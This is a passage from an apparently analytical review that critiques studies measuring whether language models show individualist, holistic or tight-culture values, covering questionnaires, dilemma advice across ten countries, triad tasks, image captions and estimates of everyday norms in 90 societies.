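The human benchmark has changed as well. In 2023 The Culture Factor, a consultancy long associated with Hofstede's framework, replaced its individualism scores with scores from newer data and different questions. The American score fell so much that its *Frequently asked questions* include an entry about the change. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, East Asian countries are now near the middle of the scale or close to the United States, and the most collectivist countries are in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Luther and Brown's distances are based on the old scores of 91 for the United States and 20 for China. Under the new scores, a Chinese model that answers like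 an American would be less surprising.

### Are Chinese models more collectivist?

Comparing models within the same study avoids the problems with the constant and the country scores. In both of Luther and Brown's papers, the DeepSeek models gave the most individualist answers. Even when prompted in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 scored 102.5, higher than all four OpenAI models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 64, higher than two of them.

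The horizontal and vertical scale gives a similar result. Three of the four Chinese models that Tang and colleagues tested (ERNIE 3.5, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-9b) scored higher on individualism than on collectivism. The margins for ERNIE (14 points) and GLM (17.5 points) were wider than for any American model, though GLM's answers were unstable across runs.

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI models as cultural beings*. They gave established psychological scales to two versions each of ChatGPT and ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu, and report that each chatbot largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of the culture its training data came from. In a further experiment, people came up with more useful solutions to local problems, though not more novel ones, when they worked with a model from their own culture.

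*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. The earlier study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom Liu and colleagues used as a proxy for Westerners. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also reports that models reflect the values of their home countries. But each model answered in its "native" language, so the difference could come from the language rather than the developer.

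In Tang and colleagues' data, one model can support both conclusions. ERNIE 3.5 scored lower on individualism than GPT-3.5 Turbo (74 against 80), which fits the findings of Tan and colleagues. But it also scored lower on collectivism (60 against 72.5), and its individualism score exceeded its collectivism score by more (14 points against 7.5). Which model is more collectivist depends on whether a researcher compares the collectivism scores, the individualism scores or the differences between them.

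Models from the same country also differ a great deal, so a developer's nationality doesn't predict a model's answers well, at least on these tests. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o mini scored 19 points higher on collectivism than GPT-4o. The American models in Luther and Brown's second paper range from 26 to 78 on individualism.

### From questionnaires to advice

People ask chatbots for advice about their job or family far more often than they ask them to rate the importance of job security. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that a model may recognise a values questionnaire and give answers that differ from its ordinary behaviour. The study therefore put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperature 0 and in fresh sessions.

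In one dilemma, the user married six months ago, and her husband and both families want her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. Others concern an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage, a hated degree course, a family that opposes therapy, and a manager who has made a bad decision. In the remaining three, the user wants to question a doctor, must choose between a religious event and a career opportunity, or has discovered serious wrongdoing by a relative. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

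The study covered ten countries and used four conditions:

| Condition | Language | Country cue | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | None | United States only |
| C2 | The country's own | None | The other nine |
| C3 | The country's own | "I am from [country]" | The other nine |
| C4 | English | "I am from [country]" | The other nine |

Ten dilemmas and three models give 30 answers for the United States and 90 for each of the other countries, or 840 in total. Two further models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. To find out how far the advice was from local values, the study subtracted an "anchor", the country's average answer to a World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. In the paper's example, advice to an Indian user about the woman's career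 gets a rating of 3.9. The anchor is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82. (The paper's full list of anchors gives India 1.00 on this question, which would make the gap +2.90.)

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest on the woman's career (1.85), the arranged marriage (1.78) and the unhappy marriage (1.44). On the manager's bad decision, the advice was 0.26 points less individualist than the anchors, and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models are individualist about private life but deferential at work. DeepSeek-V3 separately rated how much the advice stressed personal autonomy, and its ratings averaged about 4.6 out of 5.

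Jeripity Venkata reports especially large gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), and a reversal for Japan (−0.43), where the advice was more collectivist than the anchors. The paper attributes the reversal to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training data. Averaging the published anchors and ratings for every country gives a fuller picture (the gaps may differ by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding):

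| Country | Survey anchor | Rating of the advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

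India's gap is only the fifth largest, and the models' advice to Indian users was the least individualist, almost exactly at the "balanced" midpoint of 3. The models adapted more for India than for any of the other nine countries.

The United States also has a gap, of +0.65. This could mean that the models are too individualist even for Americans, or that the anchors and the ratings are on scales with different zero points. The average gap for the other nine countries is +0.77, only 0.12 more than the American one, so most of the headline figure could be an offset unrelated to culture.

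### What the advice is compared with

Subtracting a survey answer from a rating of advice makes sense only if they measure the same thing. The paper identifies its anchors by question number, and most of the numbers don't match the labels. The questionnaire of the World Values Survey for that wave has these questions under the same numbers:

| Dilemmas | Anchor according to the paper | Question with that number |
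|---|---|---|
| Degree course, manager, doctor | Q71, authority | Confidence in the government |
| Woman's career | Q75, gender | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Q45, divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child, relative's wrongdoing | Q31, obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy, religious event | Q6, religion | Importance of religion |

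Only the last one fits. The question numbers could be typos, but the anchor values suggest they aren't. For example, China has the lowest possible anchor on Q71, which is consistent with the very high confidence in government that Chinese respondents tend to report. If the numbers are right, the largest gap in the study, on the woman's career, comes from comparing advice about marriage with trust in universities, and the finding about deference at work has no clear meaning either. A question in the same questionnaire, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, would match the eldest child's dilemma much better.

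The rescaling is also doubtful. According to the paper, 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale. But Japan's anchor is exactly 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, which would mean that every Japanese respondent chose the same extreme answer. Such values are more likely if 1 and 5 stand for the lowest and highest countries in some larger set. The anchors would then show how a country ranks among others, and subtracting them from a rating of advice would be meaningless. In either case, no advice can score above 5, so Japan's gap could not have been positive on those four dilemmas. Japan's ratings (3.68) are almost the same as China's (3.65) and Mexico's (3.69), so the reversal comes from Japan's high anchor, not from unusually collectivist advice.

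The ratings are noisy too. The two judges' scores correlate at .575, so they share about a third of their variation. The judges' instructions define only points 1, 3 and 5, and only briefly. They also state which country the user is from, so a judge might rate the same advice differently for an Indian than for a German, and part of the apparent adaptation to India could come from the judging.

Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as neutral between the options, but most of the users make their wishes clear. The student hates the degree course "deeply", and the wife does not want to give up her career. In the therapy dilemma, a doctor has already recommended treatment. A model that supports a user's stated wish, or tells an ill person to follow medical advice, will look individualist whatever its values. Dilemmas in which the user wants to stay with the family while friends urge independence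 would help to separate individualist values from support for the user's wishes.

The average gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The headline t-value of 15.65 was calculated as if the 840 answers were independent, although they come from only ten dilemmas, but for Claude the gap remained significant in statistical models that accounted for this. The raw ratings also support a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the anchors, which is that the judges placed the advice on the individualist side of balanced for nine of the ten countries. Without human advice on the same dilemmas, we can't tell whether that is more individualist than what a Nigerian or Russian friend would recommend.

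### Country cue or language?

The four conditions were meant to show whether models respond to the user's language or to the stated country. The average rating was 4.23 for the American baseline, 3.94 for local-language prompts without a country cue, 3.74 for local-language prompts with one, and 3.71 for English prompts with one. Naming a country therefore seems to make the advice more collectivist. But the baseline has only ten answers per model, all rated as advice to Americans, while the other averages cover nine countries. For Claude, the confidence interval for the effect of the cue includes zero.

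Nigeria provides a cleaner test because the study used English as the local language for Nigeria. The Nigerian prompts without a cue were therefore identical to the American ones, and they got nearly the same rating (4.17). Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered it to 3.78. So a third of the answers behind Nigeria's large gap came from prompts that didn't indicate the user was Nigerian.

To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared the two conditions that name the country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English (p = .017), whereas Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (p = .034). GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference (p = .097). Jeripity Venkata interprets these results as three different ways of adapting to users. But the usual Bonferroni correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .0167, which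 Claude's result narrowly misses and Gemini's misses clearly.

The models also moved in opposite directions, which is another reason for caution. If language generally pulled answers towards local values, they should have moved the same way. Differences of 0.14 points could also have come from the prompts, which were translated with Google Translate, or from judges that rate text in different languages slightly differently. Only Hindi stands out. Without a country cue, advice in Hindi had an average rating of 3.15, while the other eight local-language averages were between 3.90 and 4.17. Naming India in an English prompt gave a similar average (3.05), so the models may have treated Hindi as a sign that the user was Indian.

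## Do models reason analytically or holistically?

In the triad task, people choose which two of three words go together instead of giving an opinion, which avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. For the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", pairing hair with beard is the analytic choice, and pairing shampoo with hair is the holistic, or relational, choice. A person's score is the percentage of items on which they chose the relational pair.

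### Two opposite results

In 2023 two teams gave this task to OpenAI's models and came to opposite conclusions.

| | Atari and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "GPT" | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Triads | 20 | 20, of which 10 were fillers |
| Repetitions | 1,100 | 10 per model |
| Human comparison | 31 populations | Averages for Chinese provinces |
| Result | Nearest to the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, at the analytic end | 87% relational for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4, above most provinces |

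Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though Jin and colleagues ran only ten repetitions. The standard deviation between GPT-3.5's repetitions was 0.06, so the standard error of its average is 0.06/√10, or about two percentage points. (These repetitions probably used temperature 1, because the paper reports no variation at temperature 0.) The results also held at other temperatures and with three other versions of the prompts. The 1,100 repetitions in *Which Humans?* make its average more precise, but they would not correct any fault in the prompt or the scoring.

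The teams may have tested different models. The main text of *Which Humans?* identifies its model only as "GPT", apart from a mention of early trials with ChatGPT. An older model could have sorted words differently, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same score, so any change would have had to happen abruptly, before GPT-3.5.

Different triads could also matter, since some relationships are more obvious than others. But Jin and colleagues took their task from research by the psychologist Thomas Talhelm, and Atari and colleagues thank Talhelm for sharing data, so the two lists may overlap or be identical. The human comparisons differ more. Nearly all the people in *Which Humans?* took the test on one website, yourmorals.org, and visitors to a psychology website may not be typical of their countries. Jin and colleagues had no Western scores, so their result shows that the models strongly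 preferred relationships, but not how far the models were from Americans on the same items.

The presentation may have differed too. Atari and colleagues introduced the triads with "In the following lists", which suggests that the model received all 20 in one prompt. If so, an early categorical answer could have made later ones more likely. In the main text of their paper, Jin and colleagues don't give the wording or explain how they presented the items.

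Scoring could also explain the conflict. A model that chose pairs at random would pick the relational one a third of the time, or half the time if the researcher discarded the pair that fits neither pattern (shampoo and beard). Random answers therefore make a strongly relational model look more analytic than it is, and Atari and colleagues had trouble getting valid answers in their early trials. But random answers could not produce a score of 87%. A reversed scoring key in one of the studies would explain the whole conflict, because 87% would become 13%, but neither paper contains any sign of one.

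The model version, the presentation or the scoring could each be responsible, and the two papers' main texts don't give enough detail to tell which. Giving the same model both prompts and both lists would be a simple way to find out.

Both results are dated, because OpenAI has replaced these models several times. There is little later evidence, but it is closer to what Jin and colleagues found. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o preferred relational pairs even more strongly than the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 did. This is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT and ErnieBot each had the thinking style of its home culture.

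### Relationships in text

A model might prefer relationships for reasons unrelated to culture. Researchers who study word meaning distinguish taxonomic relations, between members of the same category, from thematic relations, between things with complementary roles in the same event. Thematic relations come from words appearing together, as "train" and "tracks" do whether the writer is American or Chinese. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) argues that models trained only on ordinary text therefore mainly encode thematic relations.

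That argument could explain Jin and colleagues' result without any East Asian influence. But the study behind it examined word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and are far simpler than a chatbot. A large model can also learn categories from text, since encyclopedias and textbooks state them outright. If learning from text always led to relational choices, Atari and colleagues should have found them too.

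Post-training could push a model the other way. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) includes a test for small language models that resembles the triad task. The model's internal representation of a word such as "dog" should be more similar to that of another word in the same category, such as "cat", than to that of a thematic associate or an unrelated word. Only the categorical answer counts as correct, whereas cultural psychologists treat categorical and thematic answers as different styles. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for precise classification might make it look more Western on the triad task without giving it any Western values.

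### Agreeing with both sides

Jin and colleagues also used three questionnaires with answers from 1 to 7. On the Analysis-Holism Scale, a higher score means a more holistic style. One item, quoted in *Individual differences in thinking style and dealing with contradiction*, is "It is more important to pay attention to the whole than its parts". The Dialectical Self Scale measures how readily people accept contradiction and change in themselves, a tendency psychologists associate with holistic thinking. The Self-Construal Scale scores independence and interdependence separately.

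The table gives the average scores. The number in brackets after each model's score is its distance from the human average, in human standard deviations.

| Scale | Human average (standard deviation) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis-Holism | 4.87 (0.49) | 5.35 (+1.0) | 5.01 (+0.3) |
| Dialectical Self | 4.00 (0.54) | 4.59 (+1.1) | 3.97 (−0.1) |
| Independent self-construal | 4.73 (0.74) | 6.98 (+3.0) | 5.32 (+0.8) |
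| Interdependent self-construal | 4.81 (0.77) | 5.85 (+1.4) | 4.95 (+0.2) |

Jin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT thinks holistically but that its values are neither distinctly Eastern nor Western. The questionnaire evidence that GPT-4 thinks holistically is weak. Its score was 0.3 standard deviations above the human average, which is more holistic than about 61% of the human sample, assuming a normal distribution.

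GPT-3.5's scores are further from the human averages, but they suggest a general tendency to agree more than the profile of any particular culture. It answered "strongly agree" to nearly every statement about independence and also agreed unusually strongly with the statements about interdependence. A typical East Asian respondent would score high on interdependence but low on independence. GPT-4 shows the same pattern in a milder form. Such a tendency could also have raised GPT-3.5's scores on the other two scales. Reverse-worded items cancel out general agreement only if they make up half of a scale.

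The human averages are also hard to interpret because the main text doesn't give the participants' nationality. Finding that a model is more holistic than a group of Koreans would mean something different from finding that it is more holistic than a group of Americans. Averages also vary between samples. In *Individual differences in thinking style and dealing with contradiction*, participants averaged 5.29 on the six attention items of the Analysis-Holism Scale, which is close to GPT-3.5's 5.35 on the full scale.

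Jin and colleagues group the Analysis-Holism Scale with the triad task as measures of "cognitive processes" rather than values. But people who fill in the scale report which ways of thinking they believe are right, and someone can believe in looking at the whole while sorting objects by category. The two measures may therefore agree by coincidence, at least for GPT-4.

### What a caption mentions first

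Some models accept images as well as text, so researchers can also test them on attention tasks. The best-known human experiment is by Masuda and Nisbett (2001), who showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Nisbett recalls in The University Record's *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher* that the Americans usually began with a large fish in the foreground. The Japanese students generally attended to and remembered the whole scene, according to Macmillan's *Sample scene viewed differently by Japanese and American students*.

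In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025) looked for the same difference in image captions. They counted a caption as holistic if it began with the background and as analytic if it began with the main object. Most of the photos came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and another 1,000 were taken in Japan. GPT-4o classified the captions, including its own, after seeing six labelled examples.

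| Model | Caption language | Background first, COCO photos | Background first, Japanese photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 19.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | Spanish | 19.1% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | Japanese | 28.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | English | 13.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | Japanese | 21.1% | 64.6% |
| VILA-JP (14 billion parameters) | Japanese | 16.9% | 66.0% |

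Japanese captions began with the background more often than English ones, as the human experiment would predict. But on the COCO photos, most captions in every language began with an object. On these photos, VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, was less holistic than GPT-4o was in English.

The size of the language difference depends on the classifier. When Sabir and colleagues gave GPT-4o five random examples instead of six balanced ones, the gap between its Japanese and English captions fell from 8.8 to 4.4 points. Gemma's gap disappeared, with 13.5% in Japanese and 14.5% in English. Three native Japanese speakers also classified captions for 200 photos. They judged 17.75% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions to be holistic, whereas GPT-4o classified 29% as holistic. They did not classify any English captions, so we don't know how large a language difference they would have found.

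Grammar may explain most of the effect. In Japanese, the words that describe a noun come before it, so a literal translation of "a motorcycle parked near a beach" starts with the beach. Sabir and colleagues tested this with captions written by people for the COCO photos. The background came first in 12.3% of the English captions and 27.5% of the Japanese ones. Machine-translating the English captions into Japanese raised their share to the same 27.5%. Translating the Japanese captions into English lowered theirs to 16.3%.

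Sabir and colleagues conclude that the structure of a language contributes to the difference, but their results support a stronger conclusion. Translation alone, without anyone looking at the photo again, reproduced the entire gap between the English and Japanese captions. That gap is also larger than the one between GPT-4o's English and Japanese captions. The order in which a caption mentions things therefore can't show whether a model pays more attention to the background when it writes in Japanese.

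The same problem may affect research on people. *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* (2010) reports that Japanese and Chinese participants differed, which would be expected if the cause were language but not if it were a shared Asian culture. Masuda and Nisbett also tested what the students remembered, so their finding does not rest on word order alone.

### Model size and Japanese photos

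Sabir and colleagues also report that larger models better reproduce the human difference. In Japanese, GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 began with the background more often on COCO photos than the smaller VILA-JP did. But these models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The only comparison within one family is between two sizes of Gemma 3 writing in English, which scored almost the same (13.8% for the smaller and 13.5% for the larger). On the Japanese photos, VILA-JP scored slightly higher than the larger Gemma 3.

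They also found that images from Japan lead to more holistic captions. The increase is large, but it isn't limited to captions written in Japanese. GPT-4o's English captions became almost 38 points more holistic, and its Spanish captions of Japanese photos began with the background more often than VILA-JP's Japanese captions did.

The choice of photos is a likely reason for the difference. For COCO, Sabir and colleagues kept only photos in which several programs agreed on an object. They selected the Japanese photos by hand to balance scenes with a prominent object and scenes with a prominent background. A photo that is mostly landscape is likely to get a caption about the landscape, regardless of where it was taken. The share for GPT-4o in English was 26.2% in an unfiltered COCO sample, compared with 19.8% in the filtered one, so the filter accounts for part of the difference.

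Two smaller collections of Japanese images, one of 21 and one of 42, give a different result. GPT-4o's English captions began with the background 28% and 19% of the time, about as often as for COCO. Its Japanese captions did so 53% and 62% of the time. The model may describe Japanese subjects differently in Japanese than in English, but these collections are too small to establish that.

*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same psychological research but measures how well models perform on image tasks. The models did better on the Western versions than on the East Asian ones. Prompting in a language closer to the culture reduced the gap, and did so much more when the underlying language model had been pre-trained on plenty of text in that language. Such training reduced the gap even with English prompts. This suggests that training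 text affects how well a model understands images from different cultures, which is a separate question from whether it attends to objects or backgrounds.

### Is holistic thinking one trait?

The idea that all these tests measure the same thing comes from research on people. Richard Nisbett and colleagues set out the theory in *Culture and systems of thought* (2001). In their account, the holistic style of East Asians includes explaining events by their context and accepting contradiction, while the analytic style of Westerners includes explaining an object's behaviour with rules. If these habits form two coherent systems, the way someone sorts words should predict how they look at a picture.

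*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (2010) describes a large study that used ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking. The measures distinguished between groups, but people who were holistic on one were not consistently holistic on the others. Guessing a person's result on one measure from their result on another would usually be little better than chance.

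Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, reached a similar result with six instruments and 392 Czech participants. They dropped the Analysis-Holism Scale because the answers did not group into its four intended parts, and they advise against using it in its current form. They dropped another instrument partly because it was related to intelligence. Among the remaining four, different tests of the same style had an average correlation of only .09, no higher than the .11 between tests of opposite styles from different instruments.

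The contrast between East and West is also uncertain for some tasks. Lacko, Cenek and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across 11 Countries*, gave simple visual tests to almost a thousand people. The researchers' summary, the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), reports no clear divide and describes the Filipino results as very similar to the Slovak ones. The tests involved finding small shapes within patterns or recognising the larger pattern, so the study does not overturn the findings on triads. The evidence for a difference in acceptance of contradiction is stronger. A recent study that Setionago (2026) describes in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* found this acceptance strongest in East Asia and distinct from collectivism.

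Holistic thinking doesn't seem to be a single trait in language models either. GPT-4 grouped items by their relationships in 85% of the triads, but it was only slightly holistic on the Analysis-Holism Scale and had an average score for accepting contradiction. It also described itself as more independent than the human sample did, although holistic thinking usually goes with interdependence.

The two newer models are inconsistent in a different way, because which one is more holistic depends on the task. Hu and colleagues asked the American GPT-4o and the Chinese ERNIE 4.5 to describe a picture with three large fish at the front, and counted the background objects each description mentioned. This measure doesn't depend on word order, though longer descriptions tend to score higher. ERNIE mentioned 12.3 background objects on average and GPT-4o mentioned 8.7, so ERNIE was more holistic by this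 measure, whereas GPT-4o was more holistic on the triads.

Calling a model a holistic or analytic thinker because of its triad score is therefore misleading. However, the evidence comes from very few models, and comparing two models cannot show how strongly the measures are related. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same set of tests to several dozen models and correlate the scores, as they have done with people.

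## Are the models' social norms those of tight or loose societies?

Researchers have tested language models less directly on tightness than on individualism or reasoning style. No published study seems to have given a model the six statements behind the tightness scores for 33 nations. The closest evidence comes from studies that test how readily models let people break a norm, and from studies that compare models' estimates of what people in other societies find acceptable with what those people report.

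### Two measures of tightness

Gelfand and colleagues' six statements describe a country "as a whole". Respondents rate whether the country has many social norms, expectations are clear in most situations, people agree on what is appropriate, others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour, and people almost always comply. The sixth statement, that people have a great deal of freedom in deciding how to behave, is scored in reverse.

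The same people also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, singing and bargaining, were in each of 15 situations, such as a funeral, a bus, a library and a bedroom. Countries where people found few of the 180 combinations appropriate have high "situational constraint", and tighter nations tended to score higher (r = .55). (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the correlation and the rest of the text are clear.) Nationality explained 31% of the variation in constraint scores, compared with 13% for the six statements, so the concrete ratings separate countries better.

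They also suit language models better, because a model can rate singing on a bus even if the prompt names no country. The six statements need a named country, which turns them into a test of knowledge about that country.

A model's ratings can measure either its own norms or its knowledge of other societies' norms. Its own norms are what it accepts or allows when nobody specifies whose standards to use. The model could accurately estimate the norms of both Pakistan, a tight society, and Ukraine, a loose one, however strict its own norms are.

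### How readily models let people break a norm

*The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (Yuan, Che and colleagues, 2024) measured 13 cultural values in ChatGPT but used tightness only to describe countries. In one experiment, ChatGPT divided ten units of money with an imagined partner who could reject the split, and it offered less to partners from tighter countries (r = −.64). This result concerns how the model treats people from tight societies, not how tight its own norms are. The offers also rose with the partner country's economic growth (r = .71), so tightness may not explain the difference.

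*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests a model's own tolerance more directly, using scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India should wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The model chooses between following the norm and allowing the preference.

The small Mistral model almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. DeepSeek and Qwen usually chose the norm, OLMo was in between, and Llama and GPT-5.4-mini most often allowed people to follow their preference. The contrast between the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the American Llama and GPT-5.4-mini fits the tightness scores of China (7.9) and the United States (5.1). Mistral, which is French, doesn't fit, because France scored only 6.3. Post-training also seems to matter, since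 it made Llama considerably more permissive but made Mistral and DeepSeek stricter.

The models were also more permissive in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Borah and colleagues see a rough parallel with tight and loose cultures, but warn that stereotypes or prompt wording could produce it. The country in the scenario affects both which norm is at stake and how strictly people enforce it, so the test can't place a model on Gelfand's scale.

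### Estimating the norms of 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the largest study of models and everyday norms. Its human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios in 2023 and 2024. The scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations, much as in Gelfand's survey, which included 120 of the same scenarios. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The samples were not representative; on average, 70% of a society's respondents were students.

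Eriksson and colleagues prompted the model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate their average rating. They repeated this five times for every combination of society and scenario. They tested GPT-5 first, then preregistered two of their findings before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both findings held in all three later models.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Correlation with the surveyed pattern | Average error | Average offset |
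|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

The error is the average size of the gap between an estimate and the survey rating, regardless of direction. The offset keeps the direction. It was negative for all four models, which means that they estimated people to be stricter than people reported being.

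The first two columns of figures describe separate errors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose four societies rate one scenario and two models estimate the ratings.

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.0 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| Society B | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| Society C | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| Society D | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Spread compared with the survey | – | 50% | 100% |
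| Correlation with the survey | – | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order, with the right relative distances, but halves all the differences between them, an error called compression. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but swaps societies A and C, so it is wrong about which societies are strict.

The real models made both errors. Their estimates had less than half the spread of the survey ratings, and in about half to two thirds of the scenarios their correlation with the survey was below .30. When a society found a scenario one point more acceptable than the average society did, a model's estimate typically rose by 0.17 to 0.44 points, depending on the model and the region.

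Noise in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, the models' spread was 47% to 54% of the surveyed spread, and the correlations were .26 to .40. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, or using a scale from 0 to 100, did not remove the compression. The large share of students in the survey also made little difference. When the prompt asked GPT-5 about university students, its estimates correlated with the students' ratings at .30, compared with .28 for the general prompt.

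Within a single society, the models exaggerated the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, spreading their ratings across the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents did. A general preference for moderate numbers therefore can't explain why they understated the differences between societies. The models may lack information about particular societies, or they may have it but the prompt didn't elicit it. Eriksson and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

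The models did much better at ranking behaviours within a society, where their estimates correlated with the survey at .83 to .87. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to a society's average ratings than 82% of its respondents were, and GPT-5.4 was closer than 46%. A model can therefore predict a country's average ratings better than most people living there and still be poor at telling countries apart, because much of what is appropriate is the same everywhere.

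The models were also poor at estimating change. Eriksson and colleagues asked them what people would have answered twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with the differences between Gelfand's survey and the new one. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini got the direction of change right in 65% of cases, and the other three models in 46% to 52%.

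### Better on kissing than on newspapers

The correlation was weak on average but varied widely between behaviours. For GPT-5, it was .62 for kissing on the mouth, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The behaviours fell in a similar order for the other models.

The size of the cultural differences doesn't fully account for this. Some survey respondents also chose whether a critic would find a behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The models' estimates were more accurate for behaviours that people called vulgar, even after allowing for how much societies disagreed about them (partial correlations of .48 to .54). This was not true of behaviours called inconsiderate or senseless.

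A plausible reason is that people describing a foreign country write about its sexual and religious taboos but rarely mention whether people there read newspapers on the bus. A model trained on text would therefore learn only the first kind of norm. But the study did not examine the training text, and it covered only 15 behaviours.

### Development and tightness

The estimates were more accurate for more developed societies. Across the 85 societies with a Human Development Index, the correlation between development and error was between −.52 and −.77, after removing each society's average offset. Some of this apparent bias towards rich countries has a more mechanical cause.

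More developed societies also gave more widely spread ratings to the 150 scenarios, and the models' own ratings are spread too widely. If a model rates one behaviour −2 and another 2, it is off by 0.2 on each in a society whose average ratings are −1.8 and 1.8. It is off by a full point on each where the averages are −1 and 1, even though it ranks the two behaviours correctly in both societies.

Eriksson and colleagues therefore adjusted for the spread of a society's ratings and for how unusual its norms are. The standardised coefficient for development fell to −0.14 for GPT-5 and −0.17 for Gemini, and was no longer significant for the other two models. These results don't rule out an effect of development, which is hard to separate from the spread of ratings because the two correlate at .71. But a different measure also shows no Western advantage, since all four models were best at recovering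 how societies in Asia deviate from the world average.

The new survey also included Gelfand's six statements, so Eriksson and colleagues could check whether the models estimate loose societies better. If anything, the models were more accurate for tight societies, with standardised coefficients for tightness of 0.13 to 0.29 across 89 societies. The coefficients were significant for GPT-5 and Gemini, but none remained significant after adjusting for several characteristics of the societies and samples, including the shares of students and women. There was also no significant relationship when using Gelfand's older scores, which were available for 26 of the societies.

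### Asking in the local language

The main experiment used English prompts, but the survey respondents had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's translations.

| Model | Spread, English | Spread, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | .24 | .33 |
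| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | .15 | .27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | .24 | .29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | .30 | .43 |

The improvement in spread looks large for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but their average errors fell by only 0.11 and 0.02 points. The prompt's language can increase spread without adding any information about the societies. If prompting in Turkish made a model rate everything as less acceptable, whichever society the prompt named, asking about Turkey in Turkish and about Germany in German would widen the gap between the two countries' ratings.

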